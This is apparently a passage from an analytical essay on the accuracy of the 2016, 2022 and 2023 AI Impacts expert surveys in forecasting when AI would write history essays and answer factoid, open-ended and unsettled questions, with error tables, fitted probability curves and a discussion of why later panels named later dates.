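The fixed-years medians for the essay and unsettled questions were by far the least accurate of the 2016 figures. Ignoring the direction of the error, the 2016 fixed-probabilities medians missed by an average of 3.0 years and the aggregate forecasts by 3.1. The 2022 panel missed by about 4.5 years on average, although it answered six years later, when most of the tasks were already done or very close to it.

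The factoid date is the least certain in the table, because a system that satisfied the lenient reading probably existed earlier. If the milestone is instead dated to ChatGPT's release, as Levermore's and Alexander's verdicts imply, the 2016 errors become −1.5, +0.7 and +3.5 years, and the 2022 forecast becomes 4.1 years too late. The aggregate forecast would then be the most accurate of the four.

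If the milestone for open-ended questions requires beating real experts, one possible date is April 2023, when ChatGPT beat doctors on Reddit. By that measure, the 2016 forecasts were about three years too late and the 2022 forecast was 4.2 years too late.

Under the strict readings, the milestones have no firm arrival dates. The evidence only rules out success, or makes it unlikely, before certain dates, so the errors are upper limits.

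| Task | Arrival, strict reading | 2016 raw median, fixed-probabilities | 2016 aggregate forecast | 2016 raw median, fixed-years | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | Mid-2023 or later | −0.1 or lower | +2.5 or lower | +12.9 or lower | +2.0 or lower |
| Factoid question | Not met by October 2026 | −5.4 or lower | −3.2 or lower | −0.4 or lower | +0.3 or lower |
| Open-ended question | Probably after January 2023 | +3.3 or lower | +3.1 or lower | +3.3 or lower | +4.4 or lower |
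| Unsettled question | After October 2025 | +0.6 or lower | +0.6 or lower | +3.9 or lower | +6.7 or lower |

Only the factoid row gives a clear result. If AI must never do worse than an expert on an easily searched question, all three of the 2016 forecast dates were too early. The 2022 forecast could still be right, because its date, four and a half years after the middle of that survey, is January 2027.

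In the other rows, the forecasts could have been too late, about right or too early. If a blind marking trial this month found that a model consistently earned top marks on history essays and that no earlier model had, the 2016 aggregate forecast would have been 0.8 years too early instead of 2.8 years too late. Nobody has run such a trial, so under the strict reading we can't tell whether the panels' essay forecasts were too late or too early.

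### What chance did the panels give to arrival that soon?

A 50% date can be years off without being a bad forecast, if the forecaster was unsure and said so. So it also helps to know how likely the panel thought AI was to do the task by the date it actually did.

The table estimates this for the lenient arrival dates, again by averaging two gamma curves fitted to the median answers.

| Task | Years after the 2016 survey | Chance, fixed-probabilities | Chance, fixed-years | Average |
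|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 6.8 | 49% | 16% | 33% |
| Factoid question | 9.3 | 93% | 46% | 70% |
| Open-ended question | 5.5 | 10% | 38% | 24% |
| Unsettled question | 6.9 | 25% | 32% | 28% |

These figures could easily be wrong by five or ten percentage points, because they come from median answers rather than each person's own curve. (The curves for the essay and factoid questions use the same shapes and scales as the earlier aggregate forecasts. For open-ended questions, the shapes are 6 and 0.6, with scales of 1.76 and 30. For unsettled questions, they are 4 and 1, with scales of 2.72 and 18.)

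None of the 2016 panel's average probabilities was so low that the outcome should have astonished the panel. It gave about a one in three chance that AI would reach the essay milestone by the time it did. For open-ended questions, where the aggregate forecast missed by the most, it gave roughly a one in four chance. By this measure, the panel expected the milestones somewhat too late, but it was uncertain enough for its errors to be forgivable.

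The fixed-years group's first date, ten years after the survey, passed in mid-2026, so its answers can now be scored directly, which Levermore could not do. The medians AI Impacts published for that date imply that AI would do 1.65 of the four tasks. On the lenient reading, AI did all four, which gives a Brier score of 0.36. The other group's answers for the same date imply about 2.6 tasks, with a Brier score of 0.15.

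On the lenient reading, this weakly favours the fixed-probabilities framing. The evidence is weak because large language models did all four tasks, so the tasks are closer to one test of the framings than to four. No system has met the strict factoid standard, so on that standard the fixed-years group's 50% was closer to the truth than the fixed-probabilities group's 90%.

Nobody has published the 2022 panel's 10% dates for individual tasks. Alexander reports that AI reached nine of the 32 milestones earlier than the panel forecast, and that the panel had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. (He calls the range between the 10% and 90% dates a 90% confidence interval, but it covers 80%.) All four tasks here are among the nine, so the panel must have given at least three of them less than a 10% chance of arriving when they did.

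He counts factoid questions as achieved in 2022. If the date is instead September 2025, they arrived 3.2 years into a 4.5-year forecast. Assuming the 2022 panel's curve had the same shape as the 2016 panel's, the chance of arrival by then was about 24%, so the timing was not unusual. The same method gives about 6% for the essay and well under 1% for unsettled questions. Averaging the respondents' individual curves would give higher probabilities, since a few respondents probably expected these milestones soon. But when a forecast is ten years and the milestone arrives in less than one, the error is hard to attribute to ordinary uncertainty.

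### Was the 2016 essay forecast "exactly right"?

Alexander called the 2016 panel's accuracy "mind-boggling" and singled out its 2023 prediction for the essay as "exactly right". One cell in the table of errors supports him, where the fixed-probabilities median is 0.2 years (about two and a half months) too late.

That median came from only about 20 people, and the median from the other framing was more than 13 years too late. Alexander writes that 352 experts predicted the essay for 2023, but most of them never saw the question.

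Alexander raises the framing problem later in the article. His example is image classification, where one group put the 50% date at about 2020 and the other at 2026. He doesn't mention that the gap is about twice as large for the essay, his best example of a correct forecast.

The match also depends somewhat on the choice of arrival date. Using ChatGPT's release instead of GPT-4's, the same median was half a year too late. Using GPT-4's release with the adjustment for feasibility, it was 1.2 years too late. He opens his article by saying that AI started writing high-school essays "last year", meaning 2022, but his table gives 2023, presumably because the survey required high grades. With any of these dates, the fixed-probabilities group was fairly accurate for a forecast made seven years ahead.

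But the group was also lucky. The curve fitted to its answers gave only about an 8% chance that the essay would arrive within six months of the group's median. Its median answers for when the essay would have a 10% and a 90% chance of having arrived were 13 years apart. With that much uncertainty, the group wasn't claiming to know the year, and it would have been no worse at forecasting if the essay had arrived in 2020 or 2027.

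If GPT-4 counts as the milestone's arrival and the aggregate forecast as the panel's view, it is fairer to say that the panel as a whole put the milestone two or three years too late. That is a decent result, since in 2016 no program could write a coherent page on a subject such as whaling.

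## Why did the 2022 panel name later dates for tasks that were about to be done?

Between 2016 and 2022, the median dates moved later by two years for the history essay, 5.5 years for factoid questions, one year for open-ended questions and six years for unsettled questions. Language models improved greatly over that period, so a well-informed panel should have moved its dates earlier.

There are four plausible explanations:

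- People may name a distance that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten years, whatever the current year is.
- Many respondents may not have known what current systems could do.
- They may have read the conditions strictly, especially "any" question and "better than an expert".
- When a survey includes a task that AI has already done, people may assume that it means something harder.

None of these fits all the answers, and part of the shift needs no special explanation.

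### Waiting moves a forecast later

Even a consistent forecaster has to move a date later if the event hasn't happened by then. The 2016 panel's median for factoid questions was 2021, so anyone who thought in July 2022 that AI still couldn't do the task had to give a later date.

The rough gamma curve for the essay, fitted to the fixed-probabilities medians, shows how large this effect can be. It gives a 44% chance of success by July 2022. If no system had succeeded by then, the new median would fall halfway through the remaining 56%, where the curve reaches 72% (44 + 28). That is about 10.4 years after the 2016 survey, or 4.3 years after the 2022 one. So somebody who believed the 2016 curve, and learned only that AI hadn't done the task yet, would have answered "4.3 years" in 2022.

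The table repeats this for all four tasks. Each figure is the number of years from the survey to a 50% chance.

| Task | 2016 answer | 2016 answer, updated for six years without success | 2022 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 7 | 4.3 | 3 |
| Factoid question | 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Open-ended question | 10 | 4.6 | 5 |
| Unsettled question | 10 | 5.2 | 10 |

The 2022 panel's date for essay writing was two years later than the 2016 panel's, but earlier than the 2016 forecast would have been if updated only for the time that had passed. For open-ended questions, that update explains nearly all of the shift. The shifts for factoid questions and questions without settled answers are harder to explain, because the 2022 panel's dates were three and nearly five years later, respectively, than the updated 2016 forecasts. These figures are rough because the 2016 groups were so small.

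The calculation also favors the 2022 panel, because it assumes that respondents had learned nothing since 2016 except that AI hadn't done the tasks, even though OpenAI had published GPT-3 and WebGPT in the meantime.

### Do researchers always say five or ten years?

Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years for the impression it gives. He takes the idea from Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away. For smaller tasks, he suggests, "six years" might be a good way to say a problem is hard but not impossible. Six years would sound as reasonable in 2022 as it did in 2016, so every date would move six years later.

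The forecasts for factoid and unsettled questions fit this prediction well, but those for the essay and open-ended questions don't. Across all 32 tasks the median shift was three years, which Alexander describes as about halfway between Platt's Law and a perfect forecaster, whose dates change only when there is news. That overstates the case for Platt's Law. It is news when AI still hasn't done a task, so a perfect forecaster would also have moved that task's date later.

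His tables do show how rough the answers were. In 2016 the median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks and exactly five years for three. In 2022 it was ten years for six tasks and five years for 16. For eight tasks, including open-ended questions, the median fell from ten years to five, which moved the predicted date from 2026 to 2027. For three others, including unsettled questions, it stayed at ten, which moved the date from 2026 to 2032. Whether a date moved a little or a lot may therefore depend on which round number a few people in the middle of the group chose.

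This supports Alexander's view that respondents gave quick impressions, but it counts against the idea that the impressions never change, since the most common one halved. Alexander also writes that both panels put hard-sounding tasks about 50 years away, but no 2022 date in his table is more than 15 years away. Under Platt's Law, the date for human-level AI should have moved from 2061 to 2067, but according to Grace and colleagues it moved to 2060.

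The best test would compare the same people's answers in both years, but only 45 people answered both surveys. If each received four of the 32 tasks each time, the expected number who forecast the essay twice is 45 × 1/8 × 1/8, or about 0.7. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the 2016 respondents again in 2019, but they had changed the essay question.

### Poker and other tasks that AI had already done

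The 2016 panel's median date for AI playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2019. That year an AI system called Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series champion, and Alexander's three judges all agreed that it met the milestone. The 2022 panel gave a median date of 2027.

Many respondents may not have heard of Pluribus. The two conferences cover all of machine learning, and somebody who works on computer vision or robot arms has no particular reason to follow poker or essay writing. Ignorance could also explain why the panel's median for open-ended questions was five years when WebGPT was already public.

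But missing the news doesn't fully explain the poker forecast. People who had missed it should have answered about three years, as in 2016, or less, but the 2022 panel answered five. The increase could be chance, because so few people answered the question in 2016. It could also mean that some people knew about Pluribus and concluded that the question must require more, such as surviving a real tournament with thousands of entrants.

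Alexander considers this possibility and rejects it. He compares the tasks that AI had already done with five that his judges credited to ChatGPT. Respondents had no reason to find those five strange, because ChatGPT hadn't come out yet. If surprise at finding an old achievement on the list had pushed dates later, the old achievements should have received later dates than the other tasks. In fact they received earlier ones:

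| Tasks | Years until a 50% chance (2022 medians) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Four that Alexander dates to 2021 or earlier | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 4 |
| Five that his judges credited to ChatGPT | 4.5, 5, 5, 9, 10 | 6.7 |

This is decent but not conclusive evidence that surprise wasn't the main cause in 2022. The two groups contain very different tasks, and one of the five tasks is answering open-ended questions, which WebGPT had arguably already done well enough. Respondents could say that AI had already done a task, and a few answered zero years for some tasks. But the format doesn't encourage that answer, because someone who has to give separate years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance will naturally look for three different numbers.

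The survey asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, so an analyst could test the ignorance explanation by comparing language researchers with everyone else. Grace and colleagues published comparisons by region, seniority and conference, but not by research area for these tasks. In the 2023 survey, people who had published at the two original conferences and those from the four added venues gave dates within 0.6 years of each other on all four tasks. None of those venues specialises in language, so this result is weak evidence about whether specialists knew better.

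### Were they reading the questions strictly?

A strict reading doesn't fit the pattern across the four tasks, although it makes the factoid date look sensible, since no system has met the strict standard yet. Strict readers should have given their latest date to a task with strict wording. The 2022 panel gave it to the task of answering unsettled questions, which requires only "good answers" and involves no expert. That date also moved the most.

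The wording of these tasks also hardly changed between the surveys. A strict reading can explain why a date is late, but not by itself why the date moved, unless the second panel read the same words more strictly than the first. At most, strictness could have contributed together with the passage of time, since panelists who read the tasks strictly would have believed in 2022 that AI still couldn't do them, and so would have moved their dates later.

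### What changed after ChatGPT?

AI Impacts repeated the questions in October 2023, when ChatGPT was almost a year old and GPT-4 had been public for seven months. About 250 people forecast each task. Machine-learning researchers would all have known about both models by then, so the repeat survey is a good test of whether ignorance of recent progress explains the 2022 panel's late dates.

The panel's dates for all four tasks were still in the future. Grace and colleagues plotted the dates on a chart without listing them, but the chart orders the tasks by date. The essay comes second of the 39 tasks, after simple Python programs. All four tasks come before building a website that handles payments, which the panel gave at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, so none of the four dates can be later than 2028.

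The fitted curves start at zero on the day of the survey, so this method can never date a task before the survey. But if most respondents had answered zero years, the dates would have fallen almost immediately after it.

The table gives a rough date for each task and for poker. The falls and intervals come from Grace and colleagues' comparison of the 2022 and 2023 answers. About 1.3 years passed between the surveys, so a fall of 1.3 years means the date stayed the same. The last column is the 2022 median shifted by the change in the date. Its dates combine medians with trimmed means, so they could easily be off by a year.

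| Task | Fall in years until a 50% chance (95% interval) | Change in date | Rough 2023 date |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 1.2 (−0.2 to 2.7) | None | 2025 |
| Factoid question | 1.6 (−1.1 to 4.3) | 0.3 years earlier | 2026 |
| Open-ended question | 2.3 (0.2 to 4.3) | 1 year earlier | 2026 |
| Unsettled question | 5.0 (1.1 to 8.9) | 3.7 years earlier | 2028 |
| World Series of Poker | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.5) | 0.2 years later | 2027 |

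The essay forecast is surprising because the researchers' date hardly changed, even though newspapers had spent most of a year reporting that students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT. In another chart, Grace and colleagues ordered the tasks by how far the aggregate forecasts had moved, and the essay and poker are both among the 11 whose dates moved later.

If people always named a date the same number of years away, that number would not have fallen. The intervals exclude a fall of zero for open-ended and unsettled questions, but not for the other three tasks. Every interval includes 1.3 years, the fall expected if the forecast date had stayed the same, so there is no clear evidence for any single task that the date moved earlier.

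If the 2022 panel named later dates because it didn't know what chatbots could do, the dates should have changed a lot by 2023 for tasks that ChatGPT had made familiar, and not at all for poker, which people learned nothing about from ChatGPT. The dates for unsettled questions and poker fit this well. The panel's ten-year answer for unsettled questions probably came partly from not knowing how well a chatbot could discuss a disputed subject. But ignorance can't explain the 2023 date for the essay, because everybody knew by then that ChatGPT wrote essays.

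The 2022 panel may have answered carelessly. A reader commenting on thezvi, a newsletter about AI, noticed that the 2023 respondents still put winning at poker in the future. The reader blamed the survey format, saying that people have no incentive to be accurate and answer on their first impulse. The organisers paid respondents $50 regardless of their answers, and estimated that the median respondent would need 16 minutes for the whole survey. Alexander found that the order in which the 2022 panel expected AI to do the tasks barely matched the order in which AI did them (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2), which also suggests that respondents put little thought into many of their answers.

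### A stricter reading or a harder meaning?

Respondents who did think about the essay in 2023 could have had good reasons to name a future date. GPT-4's marks were uneven, and schools had begun to use AI-text detectors. Anyone who took "pass plagiarism detectors" to include these would have thought the task harder than it had seemed in 2022. That could explain why the essay date did not change, while the date for unsettled questions, which have no detector condition, probably moved several years earlier.

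Respondents could also have assumed that nobody would ask when AI will write a high-school essay if it already could, so the organisers must have meant something more demanding. In 2022 this could have affected only tasks that respondents knew AI had done, but by 2023 it could have affected all four. But the organisers had kept all the 2016 tasks on the list, whether or not they thought AI had already done them.

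**The surveys can't show whether respondents had found a condition that AI didn't yet meet or had imagined one**, because both lead to a date a few years away. Before asking for a date, the organisers could ask whether any system can already do the task and, if not, what systems still get wrong. They could also tell a random half of the respondents that AI may already have done some of the tasks on the list. If that half gave much earlier dates, the others had probably been assuming a harder task.
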